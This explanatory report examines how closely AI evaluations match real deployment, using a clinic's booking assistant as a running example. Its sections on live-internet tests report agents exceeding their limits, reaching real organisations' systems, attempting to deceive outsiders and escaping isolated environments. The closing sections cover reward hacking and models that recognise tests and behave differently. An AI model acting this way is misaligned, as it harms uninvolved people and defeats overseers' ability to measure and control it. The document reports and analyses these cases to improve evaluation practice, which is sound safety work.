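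Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets and how many must succeed. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 39 puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other model solved 45 inconsistently. These puzzles count as solved if one success is enough, but not if every attempt must succeed. Suppose the clinic's assistant books a certain kind of appointment correctly 90% of the time. It will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but the chance that it succeeds in all ten is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. A patient calls once to make a booking, so the 90% figure is the relevant one.

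### From answering to acting

In the other half of the exercise, led by Singapore, the institutes examined fraud and leaks of sensitive information. They took some tasks from tests designed for chat and changed requests from "how can I do this" to "do this for me". They then gave two models tools to carry out 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools imitated real software without affecting anything outside the test.

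One model behaved acceptably in an average of about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. In the earlier exercise with chat prompts, the averages were 85% and 74%. Seah and colleagues think the results may be a sign that models become much less safe when they have tools, but they caution that the two exercises used different models, tasks and amounts of data.

The scoring rules are another reason for caution. On harmless tasks with a hidden risk, an agent failed if it refused the task or couldn't operate the tools. The institutes also included cases too broken to judge in the total when they calculated the pass rate. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks correctly. Part of the drop therefore reflects trouble completing tasks, which would matter to a clinic but is a different problem from willingness to commit fraud.

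To isolate the effect of tools, a tester would have to give the same model the same requests with and without them. The model should also have the same information in both versions. For example, if a caller asks when his neighbour is seeing the doctor, a model without access to the calendar can't tell him, even if it would be willing to. The version without tools should therefore include the relevant calendar page in the conversation.

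Suppose the company tried 200 such requests. In 12 cases the model disclosed something only when it had tools, and in 3 it did so only in chat. If tools made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence that the tools made the model more likely to disclose information, and it wouldn't depend on comparing one model with another.

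Some of the institutes' tasks closely resemble the clinic's work. In one kind, the agent had to send information to a person who shared a name with someone else, and the safe response was to ask which person the user meant. A clinic with two patients called María García López needs its assistant to do the same. A guess in a chat test can give the tester a wrong answer, but an assistant that guesses with access to the calendar may move the wrong patient's appointment.

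Stand-in tools can also cause errors that real ones would not. A simulated search tool for GitHub, a website where programmers share code, didn't support a common search syntax that works on the real site. The agents kept using that syntax and failed. The clinic's test calendar should accept the same commands as the real calendar and return the same error messages.

Actions are harder to grade than answers, too. One automatic grader disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. Some graders passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, whereas the human reviewers counted the partial action as a failure. The clinic can avoid some of these disagreements by checking the calendar after each test call. But testers also need a log of every action, because the assistant could open three other patients'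 records before making a correct booking.

### Designing the test and tuning the harness

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises on such choices in its best-practice guide of July 2026. It calls the full set of test procedures the *evaluation protocol*, which covers the items, the prompt wording, the way testers query the model and the scoring method. The network names three principles for designing a protocol: comparability between models, external validity and cost control.

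These can conflict, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. To address this, the network separates how a model produces its answers from how testers grade them. Testers should always grade all models by the same criteria, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose. Identical settings are right for testing whether a particular prompt works better on one model than another. To learn what each model can do, testers may need to adapt the settings to each, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's ability.

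Testers make those adaptations by experiment, changing an instruction or a setting and recording both the change and its effect. The network considers this kind of elicitation important even when the aim is to measure typical performance, provided that the result reflects how the model would perform in practice. The company's score would not meet that condition if the clinic then wrote its own instructions.

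Testers can also fit a harness too closely to the test. If they keep rewriting the instructions until the assistant passes the same 200 calls, the final score will overstate how well it handles new ones. The network therefore recommends dividing the items into three separate sets:

- a few items, perhaps two to five, for initial exploration
- about 70 to 80% for tuning the prompts and settings
- about 20 to 30% for the final test, which testers don't look at until they have finished tuning.

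With 200 recorded calls, the clinic might use 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final test. But 46 calls would be too few to show that the assistant's error rate is within the 2% the clinic will accept. Even if the assistant made no mistakes in those calls, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The clinic would need about 150 final calls without an error to rule out a rate above 2% with the usual 95% confidence. The network offers its percentages only as a starting point, and the clinic would do better to decide the size of the final set first.

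The network also asks testers to record the reasoning effort, whether safeguards were on, and which company ran the model. Two companies can offer the same model with different limits on conversation length, or one can offer a compressed version that performs differently. To compare the test with the clinic's line, an auditor needs these details for both.

The guide is of limited help on tools and permissions. The network leaves tests of agents to other documents, though it says that many of the guide's recommendations apply to those tests.

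### What the system is told and what it can do

A *permission* determines which actions the harness will carry out. The clinic could let the assistant see free times, read patients' names, add appointments or cancel them. With more permissions, the assistant may take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers. An assistant that can only read the calendar may tell a caller the wrong time, but with permission to cancel, it could also remove the appointment of someone who never called.

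A test can differ from deployment in the permissions a model has and in what the model is told about them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes tests in which the two did not match. The prompts told models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. Models looking for fictional targets gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

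Anthropic found these incidents in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. In one case, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and the model obtained several hundred rows of real data. When the three models involved saw signs that their targets were real, the oldest continued, another concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from this pattern, since the incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

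These runs are hard to interpret as a measurement. The exercise wasn't sealed, so they don't show how the models behave in a sealed exercise. They also don't show how the models would behave if someone had correctly told them that they were on the internet. Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than to a failure of alignment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' own conduct, citing motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic still thought that the set-up had contributed.

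Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). In the clinic, the instruction "Do not open other patients' records" still applies if a technician sets a permission wrongly. The same mistake would make the claim "You cannot see other patients' records" false, and the model might then assume it may use any record it can see. The harness should also block the action, and the clinic should test that block separately by trying to open a record.

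### Tests on the live internet

AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) gives more detail on the 10 runs in which agents took unsanctioned action. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks, with the developers' cyber filters off. It identified 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

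By these numbers, Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did not do so in any of their 44 runs. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used. The 21% is therefore less certain than it would be if the 43 runs had been independent. An evaluator can restore the same starting conditions before every run in a sealed test, but not on the internet.

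Other features of the test made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to the agent unless it exceeded the task's limits. AISI hadn't told the agents not to use the internet in this way, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. These errors don't fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

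The most serious attempt failed because a person outside AISI became suspicious and refused to cooperate. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, but in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance. AISI staff noticed the activity through general security monitoring because the test itself had no live monitoring. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI could not have learned this by only asking models whether they would deceive strangers. The result is good evidence that such behaviour is possible, but AISI can't say how likely it is elsewhere. Access to the real internet made the tests more like deployment, while the missing filters made the system less like the versions that ordinary customers use. That combination made the tests dangerous. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its own three incidents.

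### Contained and open tests

A sealed network leaves out most of the services and people that an agent could encounter, so a model's failure there may be weak evidence about what it could do outside. An open test can include more of them, and it can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to simulate.

When an agent is tested with internet access, the people it reaches have not agreed to take part, and the evaluator can't limit the harm in advance. The results are also hard to reproduce because the internet changes. A model may also find the answers to a test online, so the network advises evaluators to disable internet access where it isn't essential.

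Even rare misbehaviour becomes likely when testers run a test thousands of times. If each run carried the same risk as those in Anthropic's review, 6 in 141,006, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 35%.

Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so this is only a rough illustration, but it shows why a low rate per run is not enough to make an open test safe.

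There are several options between a fully sealed test and an open one:

| Test setting | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed, with simple stand-in tools | Cheap and easy to repeat | The tools may not behave like real ones |
| Sealed, with working copies of the real software | Realistic commands, permissions and errors | No outside people or services |
| Sealed, with another model simulating the outside world | Can include people and services that would be unsafe to involve | The simulated replies may be unrealistic |
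| Connected only to approved services | Realistic responses from those services | The agent can still do harm through them |
| Open internet | Fewest artificial limits | Harm to outsiders, and results that are hard to repeat |

Anthropic simulated the outside world to examine the summer's incidents. It deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments, where the model could score well by cheating, and then placed it in simulated versions of the incidents, where another language model produced the result of every action. The model trained in the flawed environments attacked simulated systems, while several of Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The simulation could therefore reveal differences between models without putting anyone at risk. It is weaker evidence that the public models are safe on the real internet, where the original incidents arose from circumstances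 that nobody had planned.

Models can still escape an isolated test environment. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done so through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Evaluators have to check that the isolation works and limit the damage if it fails.

AISI and Anthropic have since made open internet access the exception. AISI requires evaluators to justify it, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that the task is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for workarounds. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the testers to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits. This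 condition is sensible, but a monitor may miss behaviour that hasn't occurred before.

The choice is much easier for the clinic, because it can copy most of what its assistant uses. It can fill a duplicate calendar with invented patients and give the assistant the same permissions it has on the real one, including permission to cancel appointments. If the assistant deletes every appointment on Friday, the tester restores the copy. The duplicate should include patients who share a name, days with no free times, and slow responses. A receptionist should also change some entries during the test calls, since the real calendar will change while a patient is deciding.

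When the clinic moves to the real calendar, it might first let the assistant propose bookings for a receptionist to approve. This is safer, but it tests the assistant and receptionist together rather than the assistant alone. Suppose the assistant gets 5 bookings in 100 wrong and the receptionist catches 4 of them. The clinic would see one wrong booking in 100 calls, below its limit of two. If it then removed the receptionist because of that result, wrong bookings would rise to five in 100.

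## Physical surroundings and the people using the system

The clinic's duplicate calendar realistically copies the software around its assistant, but it doesn't reproduce the bus a patient calls from or the patient's habit of answering "yes, yes" before the assistant has finished. Users' surroundings and behavior can change the result even when the model, language, tools and permissions in the test match those in deployment.

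### A screening tool in Thai clinics

One of the first published field studies of this problem examined a Google tool that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness if doctors find it late. In Thailand, which had about 4.5 million diabetic patients and only 200 retina specialists, nurses photographed patients' eyes and could wait ten weeks for a specialist's reading. The tool could return a result in under ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

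*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied nurses using the tool in 11 Thai clinics. The researchers visited regularly over eight months, watched the screenings and interviewed the nurses. The model rejected any photograph below a set quality, because a blur or a dark patch might hide signs of disease. But the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of their images.

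Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses thought these trips unnecessary, and some lost time retaking or editing photographs. The software also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of the day.

A laboratory test can miss all of this if it includes only usable images. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), an earlier validation on patients from Thailand's national programme, used 25,326 gradable images. That suits a test of how well a model reads usable photographs, but it leaves out patients whose photographs are unusable. Suppose a clinic takes 100 photographs, and the model rejects 20 and reads 90% of the other 80 correctly. Its accuracy on the photographs it reads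 is 90%, but only 72 of the 100 photographs produce a correct result that day.

The model's accuracy seems to have held up in the clinics. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 Thai patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020, the model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients to a specialist because of signs of disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. A hospital planning its staffing would need to know the referral rate as much as the accuracy.

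Google's team reduced the problem without waiting for a better model. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. The specialists became part of what the study measured, like the receptionist who approves the assistant's bookings.

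Slow connections cause more problems when a clinic is busy, which a test that runs one case at a time won't reveal. Suppose 30 patients arrive each hour and the software processes images one at a time, taking three minutes each. It can process 20 an hour, so the queue grows by 10 every hour. After three hours, 30 people are waiting, even though the software is as accurate on each image as before.

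The telephone assistant could have the same hidden failures. Suppose 15 out of 100 callers hang up or ask for a receptionist because the line is poor or the assistant is slow, and the assistant gets one of the other 85 bookings wrong. Its error rate among completed bookings is about 1.2%, below the clinic's limit of 2%, but 15 callers still need a receptionist. If the company tests only clear recordings, it won't find out how many callers will need one.

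### Robots in simulation and on real hardware

Robot developers have measured the effect of physical surroundings more systematically, because they want to test in simulation and need to know how well the results predict performance in the real world. They train *policies*, programs that turn camera images into movements, and run them both in a simulated room and on a real robot. They then calculate the correlation between the simulated and real success rates, which is 1 if plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

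Recent papers report high correlations between simulated and real results for simple tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated results for picking up objects with 752 real trials and reports a correlation of 0.96. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. *X2Real* (2026) tested a single policy across several tasks and reports 0.96 for general handling of objects, but only 0.74 after adding three tasks that required precision. In one of these, placing a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf, the policy succeeded in 70% of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones.

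*X2Real* concludes that its simulator is adequate for evaluation, citing a correlation of 0.84 for a measure that gives credit for partial progress. That may be fair for the tasks as a whole, but a developer who relied on the simulator for the glasses would have abandoned a policy that usually worked.

Simulated success rates can also be far from the real ones even when the correlation is high. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of real attempts and in 60%, 50% and 40% of simulated ones. The correlation is exactly 1, but the simulator underestimates each success rate by 30 points. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success, except in one case where the two were equal. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that simulated success was slightly higher than real success, so a developer can't assume that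 simulation always underestimates it.

In both cases the better policy in simulation also tended to be the better one in reality. Researchers check this with a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) explains. For each policy *i*, they find every policy *j* whose order relative to *i* differs between simulation and reality, and take the largest difference in real success, |*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>j</sub>|. They average these differences over all policies, counting zero for a policy with no such reversal. If the simulator in the example had swapped the first two policies, the violations would be 10, 10 and 0 points, an average of 6.7. The average rises only slightly when the simulator swaps two nearly equal policies, but much more when it ranks a poor policy above a good one.

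Small samples limit these comparisons. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* used 20 starting positions per task. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), which tested robots on rope and soft toys, used 16 to 27 attempts per version and attributes part of the mismatch between its simulated and real results to this small number. Correlations also tend to be higher when the policies range from very bad to very good, whereas most buyers choose among good ones.

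Simulators also let testers change one thing at a time, which is an advantage over a field visit. *MolmoSpaces* varied the lighting, added noise and obstructed the camera in separate simulated tests. But the correlations come largely from carefully paired conditions. *DREAM*, for example, matched the positions of the objects in simulation and reality. These correlations are good evidence that a simulator can imitate a known setting, but weaker evidence about an unfamiliar one, such as a stranger's dimly lit kitchen.

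### The model alone and the model in users' hands

Robots in these tests receive their tasks from the experimenter, but a model that advises the public depends on users to describe the problem and act on the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much performance is lost in these two steps.

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants each read one or two scenarios as if they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to do this with GPT-4o,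 Llama 3 or Command R+, or, in the control group, with whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site, often the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at identifying the course of action and worse at identifying a relevant condition.

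The transcripts show where the answers went missing:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model named one when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| One came up in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss, about 26 points on average, occurred before a relevant condition came up in the conversation. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first message left out information, and participants added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The second loss, at least 34 points, occurred after the right condition had come up. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct. Participants therefore had to choose among the suggestions,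 and their choices were correct only slightly more often than the suggestions overall.

The models' responses also contributed to the poor results. Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Scores on exam questions did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues matched the scenarios with 236 questions from a standard medical benchmark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenarios correctly.

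The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether higher benchmark scores will help real users or only widen the gap. The participants also read about symptoms rather than having them, so the study leaves out fear and pain. But a deployer can repeat the comparison between the model alone and the model with a user on any model, however good it is.

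The clinic's test calls are a problem because the staff who make them know what the assistant needs. A tester says that María García López, born on 4 May, wants a first appointment with the children's doctor, while a patient says only that she needs to come in about the boy. The assistant then has to ask whose appointment it is, whether he has been before and which days are possible. Calls in which testers volunteer all of this won't show whether the assistant asks for it.

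Reading the appointment back to the caller raises the same difficulty. In the earlier example, speech recognition errors alone made about 8 in 100 bookings wrong. To reduce that to 2 in 100, callers would have to notice and correct three out of every four errors. Testers with the correct appointment on a sheet in front of them will probably do so, but a caller holding a crying child may confirm the booking without checking it.

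### Novices in a biology laboratory

Skill matters still more when users have to do physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Models do well on written biology questions, and policymakers worry that the models could teach dangerous skills to untrained people.

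The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with up to 39 four-hour sessions. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous topics switched off. Participants received goals and equipment but no instructions, and staff who did not know which group each participant was in judged the results. The main question was how many participants would complete a core sequence of three tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic code.

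Four of the people with language models (5.2%) and five of those with only the internet (6.6%) completed the sequence. The first rate is 0.79 times the second, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

The interval is so wide because very few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference falls well short of showing that the models made no difference.

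Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people with models than without reached the step. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, though it uses more of the evidence.

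The participants' behaviour helps explain why the models' high scores on written tests did not lead to more completed work. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded a photograph. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment. The models often gave wrong answers about materials, which beginners have little basis for spotting. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without them increasingly believed that models would have helped.

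In the trial, the filters were off, as in a worst-case test, but the users had only four hours of training with language models, far less experience than a determined expert would have. The laboratory was fully equipped, so nobody had to obtain materials or set it up. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also tested mid-2025 models, which their developers have since replaced. Its method is now more useful than its result, because the trial measured what people achieved with a model instead of what the model could write.

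### Replacing people with simulated users

Trials like these are slow and expensive, so evaluators often have another language model play the user, as in the test of voice assistants on customer service tasks. A simulated caller can make thousands of calls overnight without putting anyone at risk, and testers can have it repeat the same request each time they change a setting.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how closely simulated users match real ones. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 written customer service tasks for airlines and shops, then repeated the tasks with the same assistant and 31 models as the customers. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

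The simulated customers were easier to serve. GPT-4o, one of the most widely used simulators, behaved quite differently from people:

| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Changing approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulators also tended to give a name, an email address and an order number at once, where a person would wait for the assistant to ask. They rarely complained when the assistant made a mistake. A simulated customer works from a written task description that contains every relevant detail, whereas a real patient may have left her doctor's letter in another room. Designers can tell a simulator to be rude or to forget things, but it will forget only the kinds of things they anticipated.

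Such instructions can make a simulator less like real users. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, it came closer to people in some respects, but its overall likeness fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the assistant's success rates with it moved further from its success rates with people. The experiment used only 50 tasks, and a better prompt may exist. Four models that developers had trained specially to imitate users did no better.

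Simulated customers can make an assistant look worse than it does with real people, as well as better. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) grouped shop tasks by how often an assistant had completed them with a simulated customer, then had people take the customer's place. On tasks the assistant had never completed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Part of the rise from zero to 30.8% would appear even if the same simulator tried again, since some tasks fail five times out of five by bad luck, but that kind of luck is a poor explanation for the drop from 60% to 39.0%.

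The same assistant's success rate also varied from 67.0% to 75.9% across four simulators. A company could therefore raise its score by several points just by switching simulators.

Simulated users also represent some people less accurately than others. Seshadri and colleagues found that the average gap between the assistant's success with simulated users and with real ones was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The assistant succeeded with 50.6% of the Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of the AAVE speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, those rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although there were only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group. A clinic whose callers are mostly older speakers of a regional Spanish should be wary of a simulator that nobody has compared with similar callers.

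Bean and colleagues repeated their medical study with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants did. They were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. They also had trouble naming conditions in different scenarios from the ones people found hard.

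Whether users believe an answer is even harder to simulate. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used an earlier experiment in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the matter up. People relied on confidently worded answers in 83 to 90% of cases, depending on the topic. One small model playing the user never relied on them, and another did in 86% to nearly 100% of cases. In a second version of the test, even the most accurate model misjudged the differences between topics by 8.3 points on average, while assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu tested only openly available models, some very small, so stronger ones may do better.

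### When simulated users are good enough

Some evidence supports using models to simulate people. Zhou and colleagues compared success rates across groups of tasks of similar difficulty. The rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points, but the rates with separate groups of people also differed from one another by 8.1 points. On that measure, the simulator was nearly as good a substitute as a second group of people, even though it behaved oddly. Wang and Hu cite earlier work in which models came close to the survey answers of particular social groups, or reproduced some answers of individuals whom researchers had interviewed at length. These results show that simulating people isn't hopeless, though answering a survey is simpler than getting through a conversation in which the other side makes mistakes.

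The robot studies suggest another defence of simulation, which is that it can rank systems correctly even if it gets their success rates wrong. This may also be true of simulated users, but the studies above offer little support for it yet. Zhou and colleagues used only one assistant in their main human comparison, and Seshadri and colleagues used only one throughout, so neither could check whether tests with people and tests with simulated users would rank assistants in the same order.

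Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each area and level of difficulty. The clinic could do this, but it should not expect the simulated calls to greatly reduce the number of people it needs. Suppose 95% of 2,000 simulated calls succeed. The clinic gives 100 of the same tasks to people and finds that 86 succeed with both kinds of caller, 8 only with the simulated one, 2 only with the person and 4 with neither. The success rate is 6 percentage points lower with people, so the corrected estimate for all the tasks is 89%.

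The uncertainty of that correction is

1.96 × √[(0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06<sup>2</sup>) / 100] ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 points either way. Had the clinic ignored the simulator and used only its 100 human calls, the uncertainty would have been about 6.4 points. The 2,000 simulated calls have added almost nothing, because the simulator is poor at predicting which tasks people will fail. They would be worth much more if it failed on the same ones.

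Simulated calls are still useful for finding faults. If the assistant books the wrong day for an easy-going simulated caller, it will probably do the same for real callers, and the clinic can fix the error before asking anyone to spend an afternoon testing the system.

### Calls from real kitchens

In a *field test*, real or typical users do realistic tasks in or near the place of use. Armed forces do something similar when they hand new equipment to ordinary crews, and NIST has a field-testing programme for AI. Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that people vary in how they phrase requests, interpret answers and work around a tool, and that most evaluations treat this variety as noise to remove. They call it "user entropy" and propose to measure it with large panels of people using commercial AI systems remotely. They have published no results, so it is too early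 to say how well such panels predict ordinary use.

The clinic can begin on a smaller scale by extending the volunteer calls it already needs for testing speech. The volunteers should include patients of different ages, who call from home or on the way to work while the assistant uses the duplicate calendar. Each should get a situation instead of a script, such as being a parent who finishes work at three and whose son has had earache since Sunday. Some should call at the same time, at eight on a Monday morning, when the real line would be busiest. The clinic should count the callers who hang up as well as the wrong bookings.

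The clinic also has to decide who judges whether a call succeeded. In Zhou and colleagues' study, customers thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that an automatic database check marked as failures. They were at least partly dissatisfied with a third of the conversations that the check passed. Either judgment can be wrong, because a database check can reject an acceptable alternative and a customer can believe an assistant that falsely claims to have made a change. The clinic could call the volunteers two days later, ask when their appointment is, and compare their answers with both judgments.

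## Whether the model can tell a test from real use

The model may find signs of a test even when the clinic's volunteers call from real kitchens and use their own words. The duplicate calendar might list patients called Prueba Uno and Prueba Dos ("Test One" and "Test Two"), or every caller that week might ask for something slightly awkward. A receptionist listening in would find the calls convincing because she would hear only the conversation. The model also processes the calendar entries, its instructions and the replies from its tools. If it behaves better when these point to a test, the clinic will measure better behaviour than its patients will get.

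*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This ability makes it harder to judge how closely a test resembles deployment, because any detail the model can detect may affect the result, even one that no person would notice.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and it can do both without behaving any differently. Only a change in behaviour makes the test result misleading. Suppose volunteers pose as patients' husbands and ask when their wives' next appointments are. The assistant tells them in a share *p* of the calls it takes to be real, and in a smaller share *q* of the calls it takes to be tests. It takes a share *r* of the test calls to be tests and, by mistake, a share *s* of the real ones. If the calls are otherwise alike,

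rate in real use − rate in the test = (*r* − *s*) × (*p* − *q*).

With *p* at 10%, *r* at 80%, and *q* and *s* at zero, the test shows a rate of 2% when the true rate is 10%. The error disappears if the model suspects a test as often in real calls as in test calls (*r* = *s*), or if its suspicion doesn't change its behavior (*p* = *q*).

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified tests of its alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) and often understood their precise purpose. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from six groups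 of tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

Models identify tests when asked far more often than they mention them unprompted. In one of the six groups, a set of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 identified 99.99% of transcripts as tests when asked, but it mentioned an evaluation in its reasoning in only 26.8% of the tests. A tester who relied on those mentions would have missed most of this ability. However, asking may itself make the model suspicious, so the share of tests it suspects unprompted probably lies between the two figures.

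A model may also mention that it could be in a test without acting on that suspicion. In their study of whether models sabotage safety research, Souly and colleagues found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The models often went on to do the task and later reasoned as if it were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not read its full reasoning, so this is weak evidence about what it recognised.

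### Evidence that recognition changes behaviour

To show that a model's suspicion of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to change the suspicion while keeping the task the same. One method is *steering*, in which researchers record the numbers a model computes internally during tests and ordinary conversations, and look for a consistent difference between the two. They then add or subtract that difference while the model answers. If the answers change although the prompt hasn't, the internal signal affects behaviour. Researchers were using this method to study models' awareness of being tested by 2025.

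*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six openly available models from four families. It measured separately whether a model's internal numbers differed between tests and other text, whether its answers mentioned tests, and whether steering changed its behavior. The most informative comparison was between versions of Olmo from different stages of training. The earliest version, trained only to predict text, already showed the internal difference. This signal grew stronger while the model learned from example answers and then stayed about the same, but the effect of steering grew at every stage. A tester who measured only recognition would have missed the change in the later stages.

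Steering is good evidence that the signal affects a model's behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much the model changes its behaviour in an ordinary test. Researchers may change the signal more than any prompt would, or disturb something else in the network at the same time.

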